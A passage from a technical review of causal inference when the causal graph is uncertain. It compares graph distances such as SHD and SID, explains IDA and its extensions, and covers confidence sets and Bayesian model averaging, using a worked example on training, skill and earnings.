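Refitting is impossible if no shared dataset contains the relevant variables. It also gives no single answer if a hidden common cause leaves the effect undetermined, or if some group never receives the treatment. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with a hidden common cause and two instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only through the treatment. Under the correct graph, the effect lies between 0.01 and 0.41. An analyst who wrongly draws an arrow from one instrument to the outcome can no longer use it as an instrument, and gets a range of −0.23 to 0.59. With wrong arrows from both, the range is −0.35 to 0.67. Analysts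 using these graphs would disagree about whether the data show a positive effect, but the structural part of their disagreement has no single value.

### Counting wrong arrows and wrong effects

Analysts who cannot refit, or who care about many interventions, can compare the graphs themselves. The most common measure is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of pairs of variables that the two graphs connect differently. It is 1 between the chain and the fork, and 2 between the chain and the reverse chain. *OCDB* (2024), a benchmark for methods that learn graphs from data, lists several variants of SHD. Some count a reversed arrow twice, so published figures are not always comparable.

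The SHD counts every wrong arrow equally. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, show why this is a problem by comparing two wrong guesses at a five-variable graph. One guess adds an arrow and the other reverses one, so both have an SHD of 1. Given enough data, the guess with the extra arrow gets all 20 effects of one variable on another right, while the guess with the reversed arrow can get eight of them wrong.

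Peters and Bühlmann therefore propose the structural intervention distance (SID), which counts the wrong effects inferred from a guessed graph. For each ordered pair of variables, an analyst uses the guessed graph to work out the effect of one on the other, adjusting for the parents of the supposed cause. If the outcome is one of those parents, the analyst concludes that there is no effect. The pair counts as an error if this procedure would give the wrong answer for at least one distribution that the true graph allows.

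Suppose the chain is true and the colleague guesses the fork. She makes three errors:

- She concludes that training does not affect skill, because skill is a parent of training in her graph.
- She adjusts for skill when she estimates the effect of training on earnings, which removes the effect.
- She does not adjust for anything when she estimates the effect of skill on training, so she mistakes their correlation for an effect.

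She is right about the other three effects, so the SID is 3 out of a possible 6. The table compares this guess with two others. Its last column gives the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between the true and predicted distributions of earnings when everyone's training is set to 1:

| Guess, if the chain is true | SHD | SID | Total variation for earnings |
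|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with a surplus arrow X → Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fork | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Reverse chain | 2 | 6 | 0.12 |

The chain predicts that 62% of workers would have above-average earnings, and both the fork and the reverse chain predict 50%. The SID is twice as high for the reverse chain as for the fork because the SID covers every possible intervention, not only training.

An SID of zero means that the guess contains every true arrow and may contain others. The distance can change if the true graph and the guess swap roles. For example, a guess with arrows scores zero when the true graph has none, but swapping the two gives a score above zero. When neither analyst's graph is known to be true, Peters and Bühlmann suggest averaging the distances calculated both ways.

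They also used both measures to test the PC algorithm, which infers a graph from conditional independences. In 100 trials with five variables and 100 observations, a random graph had a lower SHD than PC's result only eight times. But PC usually leaves several equivalent graphs possible, and the random graph had a lower SID than the worst of these in 77 trials. PC identifies which variables are connected more reliably than the directions of the arrows.

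The SID assumes that analysts adjust for parents. Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, generalise it to other methods. The analyst derives a formula for each effect from the guessed graph, and their distances count how many of these formulas are wrong under the true graph. Suppose the true graph has an arrow from each variable to every later one, and the guess is a chain in the same order. With ten variables, adjusting for parents gives 64 wrong effects out of 90, because each variable in the chain has at most one parent, so the analyst misses other common causes. If the analyst adjusts for all ancestors (direct and indirect causes) instead, every effect is right and the distance is zero.

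A distance of zero is reassuring only for analysts who use the method that the distance is based on. For example, the ancestor-based distance is zero when the true graph is the mediator graph and the guess is the chain, but multiplying the chain's weights still gives 0.30 instead of 0.20.

These distances can also compare classes of Markov equivalent graphs. The chain and the reverse chain are as far apart as possible as individual graphs, but the distance between their classes is zero because both belong to the same class. That class alone does not determine any of the six effects.

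*Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (Li and Kilbertus, 2025) extends the approach to graphs with hidden common causes. For each effect, the method lists the formulas that each graph supports and calculates the share of one graph's formulas that the other does not support. It needs no data, so two experts can use it when they cannot refit their models. But the computing time grows very quickly with the number of variables, and the experiments used only five variables. If both graphs imply that the data cannot determine an effect, the distance for that effect is zero, even if the experts would give very different numbers for it.

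The SHD remains a standard measure. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) reports it in the main text and puts the ancestor-based distance in an appendix.

### Measuring how wrong the effects are

A count of wrong effects does not distinguish a small error from a large one. Garant and Jensen (2016), in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, illustrate this with a variable V₃ that has two independent causes, V₁ with a weight of 1 and V₂ with a weight of 0.1. All the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Omitting either arrow gives an SHD of 1 and an SID of 1. But if someone sets V₁ to 2, a model without the strong arrow is 0.68 away from the truth in total variation. If someone sets V₂ to 2, a model without the weak arrow is only 0.08 away. (The 0.08 treats V₁ as fixed. If V₁ varies as usual, the distance is about 0.06.)

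Total variation also picks up changes in the spread of an outcome, which a comparison of averages would miss. However, it does not show whether the outcome rises or falls, and it cannot exceed 1, so it barely distinguishes large errors from very large ones. It also combines errors in structure with errors in weights, since a correct graph with bad weights will predict the wrong distribution. To isolate structure, the analysts have to compare refitted models. The accounting identity then becomes an inequality, because distances have no sign and cannot offset each other. The distance between the analysts' stated predictions is at most the distance between their refitted predictions plus the distance between each analyst's stated and refitted predictions.

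Dhanakshirur, Laumann and colleagues (2023), in *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs*, propose a version of the SID that accounts for how much the two graphs' interventional distributions differ. For each pair of variables, they fit both graphs to the same data and compare the resulting interventional distributions, averaging over the observed values of the cause. They add up the results for all pairs. In an example with weights of 10 and 1, omitting the stronger arrow gives a distance of 0.39 and omitting the weaker one gives 0.23.

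These numbers are harder to interpret than total variation because they are not differences in probability. The method also assumes no hidden common causes. Still, taking size into account can change which algorithm looks best. On simulated graphs with 10 or 20 variables, GES scored better than PC on both the SHD and the SID, but PC scored better on the continuous distance.

### Experiments on three software systems

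Garant and Jensen tested these measures on three real systems whose causal effects they could measure by experiment: the Java Development Kit, which compiles and runs programs; the database system Postgres; and web requests. For each program, query or request, they tried every combination of several settings and recorded outcomes such as running time. To imitate observational data with a common cause, they then kept only one run for each, choosing it so that the settings depended on a characteristic of the program, query or request.

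For each system, they drew a graph that gave consistent estimates of the effects. They then altered it, one setting at a time, either by removing all the arrows from that setting to the outcomes or by drawing arrows from it to every outcome. Finally, they compared the predictions of the altered and original graphs. The distances below are sums of total variation over all pairs of settings and outcomes, and the figures for arrows and distances are medians:

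| System | Cases | Arrows removed | Distance | Arrows added | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 473 | 2 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Postgres | 5,000 | 4 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Web requests | 2,599 | 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.06 |

Garant and Jensen conclude that missing arrows did two to five times as much damage as surplus ones. The SHD counts both kinds of error equally, and the SID doesn't count surplus arrows at all. Surplus arrows still did some damage, because they add weights to estimate. They did the most damage in the Java system, which had the fewest cases.

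The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference for Postgres and web requests, where the typical alteration removed more arrows than it added. Dividing the median distances by the median numbers of arrows gives a rough distance per arrow. This is about 0.09 for a missing arrow and 0.06 for an extra one in Postgres, and about 0.21 and 0.06 in Java.

In simulated networks, Garant and Jensen also made the causal effects ten times stronger or weaker than usual and learned the graphs with three algorithms. Weaker effects raised the SHD and the SID but lowered total variation. Weak effects are hard to detect, so the algorithms made more structural errors, but each error changed the predictions less.

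Li and Kilbertus later found a correlation of 0.82 between the SHD and their own distance, which does not measure the size of effects. Pairs of graphs with the same SHD still varied substantially in that distance. The number of wrong arrows therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to how many effects are wrong, but Garant and Jensen's results suggest that it is a poor guide to the size of the errors.

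*Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024) uses several measures to rank methods for learning causal graphs. The rankings from graph-based measures did not correlate with one another, but the rankings from measures of interventional predictions largely did.

### Missing, surplus and reversed arrows

People sometimes assume that errors in structure matter more than errors in weights. The running example shows that this depends on the kind of structural error and the strength of the arrow. Suppose the chain is true and the weight on Z → Y is 0.6. With unlimited data, the errors in the predicted effect of training on earnings would be:

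| Mistake | Error if the weight on X → Z is 0.5 | Error if it is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus arrow X → Y | 0 | 0 |
| Missing arrow X → Z | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Reversed arrow X → Z | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Weight on X → Z too high by 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Omitting or reversing an arrow causes a larger error than misjudging its weight by 0.2 if the arrow is strong, and a smaller one if it is weak. A missing arrow and a reversed one cause the same error here, but the reversed arrow also leads to a false prediction that raising skill would increase training.

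*Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (2022) tested surplus, missing and reversed arrows, the last of which Garant and Jensen's software experiments did not include. In its simulations with five variables, the task was to choose interventions that would bring the system close to a desired state. Surplus arrows reduced performance only mildly, while missing and reversed arrows caused errors that more data could not correct. Li and Kilbertus made single changes to random graphs and found that reversing one arrow could change many of the formulas for effects. Adding or removing a hidden common cause changed the least on average, but occasionally a great deal.

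*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives surplus arrows the largest penalty, 1 compared with 1/3 for a reversed arrow and 1/4 for a missing one, because surplus arrows may introduce spurious correlations. This weighting is a design choice, not an experimental result, and it conflicts with the evidence from simulations and software. But surplus arrows can make predictions less precise when there are hidden common causes. In the example with two instruments, two surplus arrows increased the width of the range for the effect from 0.40 to 1.02, and the analyst could no longer tell whether the effect was positive.

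## Bounding the effect over all plausible graphs

The economist and her colleague cannot tell from their data which way the arrow between training and skill points, and they may not want to assign probabilities to their graphs. They can still agree that raising training by one standard deviation raises earnings by either 0.30 or zero, as long as the true graph is one of those they considered. With more variables, analysts need a systematic way to find all the plausible graphs and the effects they imply.

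### Finding the possible effects with IDA

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, introduced a method called IDA, short for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent". It assumes that the variables are jointly normal and have no hidden common causes. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. To find the possible effects of X on Y, an analyst follows four steps:

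1. Estimate the equivalence class. The PC algorithm returns a graph with an undirected edge wherever equivalent graphs disagree about an arrow's direction.
2. List the possible sets of direct causes of X. Each undirected edge at X can point towards X or away from it, but combinations that create a new unshielded collider are not allowed.
3. For each set, regress Y on X and the variables in the set, and record the coefficient of X. If Y itself is in the set, record zero.
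4. Collect the results.

The third step works because the direct causes of X are always a valid adjustment set when there are no hidden common causes.

In the running example, PC finds that training and earnings are independent given skill, and returns X − Z − Y. Training therefore either has no direct causes or has skill as its only direct cause. In the first case, the effect is the coefficient from regressing earnings on training alone, which is 0.30. In the second, the regression also includes skill, and the coefficient on training is zero. The set of possible effects is {0, 0.30}.

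The class contains three graphs but needs only two regressions, because skill is the only direct cause of training in both the fork and the reverse chain. Maathuis and colleagues give a larger example with three undirected edges. These edges can be directed in eight ways, four of which are valid. Two of the four give X the same direct causes, so three regressions are enough.

This also makes the method fast, since it only has to examine the edges next to X. With 14 possible causes, listing every graph took more than 48 hours in at least one of ten trials, while this shortcut took an average of 0.15 seconds. The shortcut finds the same values but does not record how many graphs imply each one. That matters little here, because a count of graphs is not a probability. In the running example, two of the three graphs imply zero and one implies 0.30, but this does not make zero twice as likely.

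More important, the shortcut does not record which effects go together. In the running example, the possible effects of skill on earnings are 0 and 0.60. If training raises earnings by 0.30, skill must raise them by 0.60, but two separate lists would not show this.

In the second survey, the set for training and earnings is {−0.13, 0, 0.20}. Reporting the range from −0.13 to 0.20 would be less informative, because it includes values, such as 0.10, that no graph in the class implies.

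Maathuis and colleagues developed IDA to find genes that affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium produces. They had data on 4,088 genes but only 71 samples. No gene had more than five possible effects, and over three quarters had only one. They ranked the genes by the smallest absolute value among each gene's possible effects, because the true effect must be at least that large if the assumptions hold. Only one of their top ten genes was also in the top ten of a standard regression method, which doesn't show that IDA is better, only that the methods differ. In 2010, the same group provided stronger evidence from yeast, where 234 gene-deletion experiments supplied the true effects. IDA identified the strongest effects better than two standard regression methods did.

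### Listing each possible effect once

To find the effect of skill on earnings in the running example, IDA regresses earnings on skill alone for the fork, and on skill and training for the chain. Both regressions give 0.60 with unlimited data, but in a sample they might give 0.59 and 0.61. IDA would list both numbers, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the fork and the chain imply different effects.

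Guo and Perković (2020), in *Minimal Enumeration of All Possible Total Effects in a Markov Equivalence Class*, show how to avoid these duplicates. They start from the result that the data determine the effect of X on Y if every path that could carry the effect starts with an edge whose direction is known. If some of these paths start with an undirected edge, their algorithm takes the shortest such path and splits the graphs into those where its first edge points away from X and those where that edge points towards X. It repeats this within each group until the data determine the effect for that group.

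For the effect of skill on earnings, the algorithm groups the graphs by the direction of the arrow between the two. The effect is zero if that arrow points to skill and 0.60 if it points to earnings, whichever way the arrow between training and skill points. The algorithm therefore lists two effects instead of three.

Starting with the shortest path is essential. In an example with four variables and seven possible graphs, Guo and Perković find three distinct effects, but orienting the edges in the wrong order gives four. In another example, the possible effects were 3, 2, 1.8 and 0. From 100 observations, the original IDA returned 2.9, 2.1, 2.2, 1.9 and 0, with 2.1 and 2.2 both estimating the same effect. The new algorithm takes about twice as long as IDA but doesn't assume linear effects.

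### Using background knowledge

Analysts often know something about the graph that the data do not show. They may know the order in which events happened, or have results from an earlier experiment. In the running example, different facts narrow the sets by different amounts:

| What the analysts know | Possible effects of training on earnings | Possible effects of skill on earnings |
|---|---|---|
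| Nothing more | 0, 0.30 | 0, 0.60 |
| Earnings came last | 0, 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Training affects skill | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Skill affects training | 0 | 0, 0.60 |

Knowing that earnings came last rules out the reverse chain, which settles the effect of skill but not that of training. Knowing that training affects skill settles both effects, because skill must then affect earnings. An arrow from earnings to skill would make skill a collider, which the correlations rule out.

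Dates can mislead if they show when somebody measured a variable instead of when it took its value. Workers who take a skills test after the course may have had those skills before the course started.

Measuring another variable can also help. Suppose living near the training centre makes people more likely to train but has no other direct effect. If training builds skill, people who live nearby should be more skilled on average. If firms instead choose skilled workers for training, distance and skill should be unrelated. The comparison fails if a hidden common cause links distance to skill, for example because skilled workers move to cities with more training centres.

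### Allowing for hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can make IDA return a single effect that is wrong. Maathuis and colleagues describe a case in which one hidden variable affects X₁ and Y, and another affects X₂ and Y. Neither X₁ nor X₂ affects Y, but both are correlated with Y and not with each other, so PC returns X₁ → Y ← X₂. IDA then estimates a single nonzero effect for each, even with unlimited data.

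*Estimating Causal Effects with Ancestral Graph Markov Models* (Malinsky and Spirtes, 2016) extends IDA to allow for hidden common causes. Its method, LV-IDA, replaces PC with the FCI algorithm, whose output can include double-headed arrows for hidden common causes. LV-IDA lists the graphs compatible with this output and searches each one for a valid adjustment set. If it finds no such set, it records "NA" instead of a number.

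They illustrate the difference with a simulated system of eight measured and four hidden variables, and unlimited data:

| True effect | IDA | LV-IDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.894 | 1.345, 1.481 | NA, 0.894, 1.345, 1.707 |
| 1.143 | 1.603, 1.662 | NA, 0, 1.143, 1.662 |

IDA misses both true effects. LV-IDA includes them, but when its set of estimates also contains NA, the numbers in the set are not bounds, because the effect in some graph may lie outside them. For training and earnings in the running example, LV-IDA's rules give zero and NA. The 0.30 becomes NA because a hidden common cause could account for any part of the correlation between training and skill.

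In 100 simulated graphs with 15 variables, four or five of them hidden, about 13% of LV-IDA's sets included NA. For the other sets, its mean squared error was 0.022, compared with 0.056 for IDA. Malinsky and Spirtes calculated these errors from the value in each set closest to the truth, which an analyst would not be able to identify in practice.

Some of the NAs are avoidable, because LV-IDA only looks for adjustment sets and an effect can sometimes be calculated in other ways. In 2015, Antti Hyttinen, Frederick Eberhardt and Matti Järvisalo combined a logic solver with the do-calculus, a complete set of rules for deriving the results of interventions from observational data. Malinsky and Spirtes say this approach may determine some effects that LV-IDA cannot, but they expect it to be much slower on large graphs. Other NAs will remain with any method. Guo and Perković cite a proof that if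 the equivalence class does not determine an effect, at least one graph in the class does not determine it either.

### Bounds from partial knowledge

IDA uses the data to decide which graphs are plausible, while *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on experts. The experts name the arrows they are sure of and those they rule out, and the method searches for the smallest and largest effects among the remaining graphs. In an example with four variables, requiring three arrows and forbidding two leaves five graphs.

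With more variables, there are too many graphs to check one by one, so the method uses gradients, as in training a neural network. It gives each uncertain arrow a number that controls how likely the arrow is to be present. At each step, it uses these numbers to draw a graph, finds an adjustment set and estimates the effect with one regression. It then changes the numbers to increase the estimate, with a penalty for graphs that contain loops. A second search decreases the estimate in the same way. The researchers also tested a version that draws only graphs without loops, but it cannot guarantee that the sure arrows are included.

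The search does not check whether a graph fits the data. This protects analysts from errors in independence tests, but it can widen the range by keeping graphs that the data contradict.

Padh and colleagues ran 5,670 simulations with three to nine variables, telling the method some of the arrows that were in the true graph and some that were not, chosen at random. The ranges included the true effect in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the version. On average, they were more than twice as wide as necessary, though a few cases with very narrow true ranges inflate this figure. Some of the extra width comes from a standard deviation the researchers added at each end to allow for sampling error. Checking every graph quickly became impractical as the number of graphs grew, but the method's search time hardly changed.

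The method is not guaranteed to find the most extreme effects, because a gradient search can stop at a graph that is better than similar graphs but not the best overall. The method also assumes there are no hidden common causes.

Padh and colleagues also used data on 747 children from a trial of home visits for babies with low birth weight. They used a version with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect was 4.7. The method gave a range of 2.4 to 7.2. Each end had a standard deviation of about 2 across repeated samples, so the range is only weak evidence that the effect is positive.

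### Weak correlations and uniform consistency

The equivalence class is an estimate. IDA removes an edge when a test detects no dependence, but a dependence may exist and be too weak to detect in the sample.

Suppose that in a third region, the correlations are again 0.5 between training and skill and 0.6 between skill and earnings, but only 0.02 between training and earnings. All three variables are connected, and the possible effects of skill on earnings are 0, 0.60 and 0.79. With 1,000 workers, a test at the 5% level would miss the correlation of 0.02 about nine times in ten, and PC would then treat training and earnings as unrelated. But among equally skilled workers the two have a strong negative correlation, so PC would make skill a collider, X → Z ← Y. IDA would then give 0 as the only possible effect of skill on earnings, although the effect is 0.79 if the economist's mediator graph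 is true.

In this example, the training has a direct negative effect on earnings that almost cancels the benefit of the skills it builds. A survey of 10,000 workers would have about an even chance of detecting the correlation. If the correlation were 0.002, the survey would need about a million workers for the same chance.

For any particular nonzero correlation, a large enough sample will almost certainly lead to the right class, a property called pointwise consistency. Ni contrasts this with uniform consistency, which requires one sample size that works for every distribution under consideration. No such sample size exists here, because for any sample size there is a correlation too small to detect.

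James Robins, Richard Scheines, Peter Spirtes and Larry Wasserman developed this argument in a 2003 paper on causal inference with possible hidden common causes. They showed that methods based on faithfulness can be pointwise consistent, but that no test for a causal effect in this setting can be uniformly consistent. An analyst who relies on faithfulness alone can therefore never know whether a sample is large enough.

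One response is to assume that weak dependences do not occur. Maathuis and colleagues prove that IDA finds the right set in large samples if every nonzero partial correlation exceeds a threshold that shrinks slowly as the sample grows. This assumption is more reasonable in some subjects than in others. Exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence in most systems, but near-cancellation would be much less surprising. Ni cites an analysis showing that a substantial share of possible weights violates such assumptions.

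### Confidence intervals that include the graph

Many analysts learn a graph from their data and then calculate a confidence interval as though they had known the graph from the start. The interval is too narrow because it ignores the chance that the graph is wrong. Strieder and Drton (2023), in *Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models*, propose intervals that cover uncertainty about both the graph and the weights. They assume linear effects, no hidden common causes and normal errors with equal variances. Under these assumptions, unlimited data would identify the graph.

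Their method tests every possible size of the effect. To test 0.20, for example, it looks for a causal order of the variables and a set of weights that together give an effect of exactly 0.20 and fit the data nearly as well as the best model. If it finds them, 0.20 stays in the confidence set. This set can be an interval with a separate point at zero, such as 0.15 to 0.35 and 0, which means that X either affects Y by an amount in that interval or has no effect.

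The method only needs to consider causal orders, because an unnecessary arrow can have a weight of zero. Six variables have 720 orders but about 3.8 million graphs. Strieder and Drton used the method with up to 12 variables, which have more than 10²⁶ possible graphs.

In simulations with six variables, their main 95% confidence sets contained the true effect at least 98% of the time. They compared these sets with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, learns a new graph and estimates the effect. When the weights were weak, the bootstrap's intervals contained the true effect as little as 70% of the time.

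Strieder and Drton also applied the method to measurements of 10 proteins in 853 human cell samples. Their confidence sets covered 84 of the 90 effects between pairs of proteins, compared with 66 and 72 for two bootstrap methods. The effects treated as true were regression estimates based on the generally accepted protein graph, so the comparison depends on that graph being correct. In 67 of the 90 cases, the confidence set contained both zero and nonzero effects. Such a set reflects the uncertainty, but a biologist could not use it to decide whether one protein affects another.

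The equal-variance assumption allows a confidence set to exclude zero. Without it, any jointly normal data fit a graph in which Y comes before X, as long as the graph has enough arrows. X has no effect on Y in that graph, so every confidence set would include zero. IDA can exclude zero without assuming equal variances only because it treats a dependence it cannot detect as absent, and that step failed in the third region.

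Simulations suggest that the method still works when the error variances differ slightly, but it would not work on the standardised variables in the running example.

Ni describes a 2026 method by Samuel Wang and colleagues that relies on other features of the errors. For each causal order, it regresses every variable on the earlier ones and tests whether the residuals behave like independent errors. It then constructs a confidence set for the effect from the orders that pass. If no order passes, the model's assumptions are probably wrong. The method's guarantee is pointwise, so no fixed sample size is certain to be enough.

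### Wide sets and missing graphs

A set of possible effects can be too wide to guide a decision, or the graphs used to compute it can leave out the true one. Guarding against one problem tends to make the other worse, because each assumption that narrows the set might also exclude the true graph.

Padh and colleagues tested this in another 3,150 simulations, with the PC algorithm in place of the expert. They ran PC several times with the variables in different orders, treating an arrow as certain if it appeared in every run and ruling it out if it never appeared. In linear models, the version that draws only graphs without loops produced narrower ranges relative to the true bounds than before, but the share of ranges that included the true effect fell from 100% to 96%. PC had sometimes made the same mistake in every run. All the runs used the same data, so their agreement was weaker evidence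 than agreement between independent experts would be.

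## Averaging predictions over graphs

The set {0, 0.30} does not show that the economist and her colleague both find the chain more plausible than the fork. If they are willing to assign probabilities to the graphs, they can combine the predictions into a single distribution for the effect of training on earnings. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging.

### From prior probabilities to an averaged prediction

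The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each graph G a prior probability, P(G).
2. Calculate each graph's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data D averaged over all the causal weights θ that the graph allows: P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | G, θ) P(θ | G) dθ.
3. Multiply each prior probability by the marginal likelihood, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1. The results are the posterior probabilities, P(G | D).
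4. Average the graphs' interventional distributions in proportion to these probabilities: P(y | do(x), D) = Σ P(G | D) × P(y | do(x), G, D).

The last factor in step 4 is itself an average over the weights that remain plausible given the data. Griffiths and Tenenbaum used causal support, the logarithm of a ratio of two marginal likelihoods, to judge whether an arrow exists.

Suppose the analysts agree on prior probabilities of 0.48 for the chain, 0.24 for the fork, 0.08 for the reverse chain and 0.20 for the collider. The correlations rule out the collider and fit the other three equally well. Dividing the three remaining priors by their sum, 0.80, gives posterior probabilities of 0.60 for the chain, 0.30 for the fork and 0.10 for the reverse chain.

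Graphs with surplus arrows would also fit, but step 2 penalises them because the average includes many values of the extra weight that fit badly. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova, 2026) uses a standard approximation in which a surplus arrow divides the marginal likelihood by roughly the square root of the sample size, which is about 32 for 1,000 workers.

If the survey estimate of the effect in the chain is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the other two graphs imply exactly zero, the averaged effect is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18, a value that none of the graphs implies. The averaged distribution has 40% of its probability at zero and 60% spread around 0.30, and the chance that the effect lies within 0.05 of 0.18 is only about 5%. The mean can still be useful for some decisions, but a reader who sees only the mean will think a moderate effect is likely.

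### Splitting the variance into weights and structure

The uncertainty about the effect has one part that comes from weights and another that comes from structure. Let τ be the effect, p_G the posterior probability of graph G, m_G and v_G the mean and variance of τ if G is true, and m the overall mean. The mean of a squared quantity is its variance plus its squared mean, so the average of τ² over all graphs is Σ p_G (v_G + m_G²). Subtracting m² gives the overall variance:

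Var(τ) = Σ p_G v_G + Σ p_G (m_G − m)²

The first sum is the average variance within graphs, which reflects uncertainty about weights. The second is the variance of the means between graphs, which reflects uncertainty about structure. In the example, the first sum is 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.0015 and the second is 0.6 × (0.30 − 0.18)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.18)² = 0.0216.

| | Original survey | Survey 100 times as large |
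|---|---|---|
| Variance within graphs | 0.0015 | 0.000015 |
| Variance between graphs | 0.0216 | 0.0216 |
| Share from structure | 94% | 99.9% |
| Overall standard deviation | 0.152 | 0.147 |

A hundredfold increase in data nearly eliminates the uncertainty about weights but barely changes the overall standard deviation. As Ni points out, an analyst who selects one graph and reports only the uncertainty within it leaves out the uncertainty about which graph is correct. An economist who picked the chain would report a standard deviation of 0.05, a third of the overall value.

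The split depends on the intervention. The chain and the fork both predict 0.60 for the effect of skill on earnings, so the between part for that effect comes entirely from the 0.10 probability of the reverse chain. The between part is still 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.60² = 0.0324, because the effect is twice as large.

The split also depends on who supplies the probabilities. Averaging lets the economist and her colleague each express doubt, but they can still predict different effects. If the economist gives the chain a probability of 0.9 and her colleague gives it 0.2, they expect effects of 0.27 and 0.06.

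### Why the data do not change the odds of equivalent graphs

By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds of the chain against the fork are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. The two graphs can generate the same distributions. If the analysts choose priors on the weights that imply the same prior over those distributions under both graphs, the ratio is 1 for every possible dataset. The odds in the example therefore remain two to one after the survey.

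Priors with this property are called score-equivalent. The usual method for constructing them comes from a 2002 paper by Dan Geiger and David Heckerman, and Castelletti and Consonni (2021) use it in *Bayesian graphical modeling for heterogeneous causal effects*. The analyst states a prior for the weights of one complete graph, in which an arrow joins every pair of variables. All the other priors follow from it, because a variable with the same parents in two graphs must have the same prior in both.

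Giving every graph the same prior probability is still a judgment, because it assumes that an arrow's probability depends on how many of the graphs contain it. Ghosh and colleagues work through the chain and its two equivalents. Each graph gets a probability of one third, so the arrow from the first variable to the second gets one third and the arrow from the second to the third gets two thirds. The averaged effect of training on earnings would be 0.10.

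Ni describes a theorem by Chaudhuri and colleagues showing that the posterior probability of the correct equivalence class approaches 1 as data accumulate. The theorem does not establish how that probability divides among the graphs in the class.

### Priors that favour a direction

Other priors do let the data favour one direction. Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, start from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that knowing the distribution of a cause gives no information about how the effect responds to it. They therefore put independent priors on the cause's distribution and the effect's response. If the true direction is X → Y, these priors are usually no longer independent when rewritten for Y → X. They prove that two models that can produce the same distributions have equal marginal likelihoods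 on every dataset only if each model's priors remain independent when rewritten for the other direction.

A small invented example shows how a preference arises. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1. For the graph X → Y, an analyst gives independent uniform priors to the probability that X is 1, the probability that Y is 1 when X is 0, and the probability that Y is 1 when X is 1. For Y → X, the analyst does the same with the variables swapped. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of records in which X is 1 and 0, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers for Y. The integrals then simplify to:

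P(D | X → Y) / P(D | Y → X) = (m₁ + 1)(m₀ + 1) / [(n₁ + 1)(n₀ + 1)]

If 10 of 100 records have X = 1 and 50 have Y = 1, the ratio is (51 × 51) / (11 × 91) = 2.6. With even prior odds, this gives X → Y a probability of 72%. Under X → Y, the overall rate of Y is an average of two separate rates, which makes extreme values less likely, while all rates of X are equally likely beforehand. The variable with the more lopsided rate therefore looks like the cause. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the ratio is only 2.8, so adding more such records never settles which variable is the cause.

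Researchers disagree about whether this ratio of 2.6 is evidence. Ni warns that a preference like this may be "an unintended consequence of parameterization rather than evidence about causal direction". *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) takes the opposite view. The classic equivalence results prove only that each graph has some weights that reproduce the data, and those weights may be more plausible for one graph than for another. Both positions are consistent, and choosing between them depends on where the priors came from. The ratio is evidence if the analyst believes that nature picks such rates uniformly and independently, but not if the uniform prior was just a convenient default.

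For the economist and her colleague, the two approaches agree. They disagree only about the direction of the arrow between training and skill, because the chain and the fork share the factor P(y | z). Dhir and colleagues show that if both variables in a pair are normal and standardised, and the analyst uses the same prior for each direction, the marginal likelihoods are equal. Without standardisation, only one family of priors, the normal-Wishart, makes them equal. But the units of measurement can then affect the result, so Dhir and colleagues recommend standardising.

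Their method has more information about direction when relationships are curved or the errors have unusually shaped distributions. Their main model allows both, and its estimated error rate was zero in 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations that matched its priors. If real data don't match the priors, this estimate can be off by up to half the sum of two total variation distances, one for each direction, between the model's distribution over datasets and the true one. On real pairs of variables with a known direction, the method scored 78.3 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100, while the best rival scored 76.6. It also came first on three of four collections of artificial pairs. These scores suggest that the direction can often be recovered, though real pairs remain hard. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) uses Bayesian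 neural networks to make the same comparison of marginal likelihoods.

All of this assumes that the two variables have no hidden common cause.

### Computing the posterior for many variables

Three variables have only 25 possible graphs, so an analyst can score every one. With six variables there are millions, and most methods sample graphs instead. The standard technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), starts from one graph and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding or reversing an arrow. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes the time spent at each graph proportional to its posterior probability in the long run. The analyst calculates the effect in each sampled graph and averages the results.

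For jointly normal data, Ni cites a 2021 method by Federico Castelletti and Guido Consonni that averages intervention effects in this way. *BCDAG* (Castelletti and Mascaro, 2022) describes a software package for the same kind of data. Its prior joins each pair of variables with a fixed probability. Each variable's weights and error variance have an independent prior, chosen so that equivalent graphs score equally. These choices make the normal case manageable because they give the marginal likelihood an explicit formula with one factor per variable. Changing an arrow then means recalculating only the factors for variables whose parents have changed. The program also draws a set of weights for each sampled graph, so the spread of the resulting effects includes both parts of the variance. *Bayesian causal inference in probit graphical models* (Castelletti and Consonni, 2020) extends the approach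 to binary outcomes and applies it to gene expression in breast cancer stem cells.

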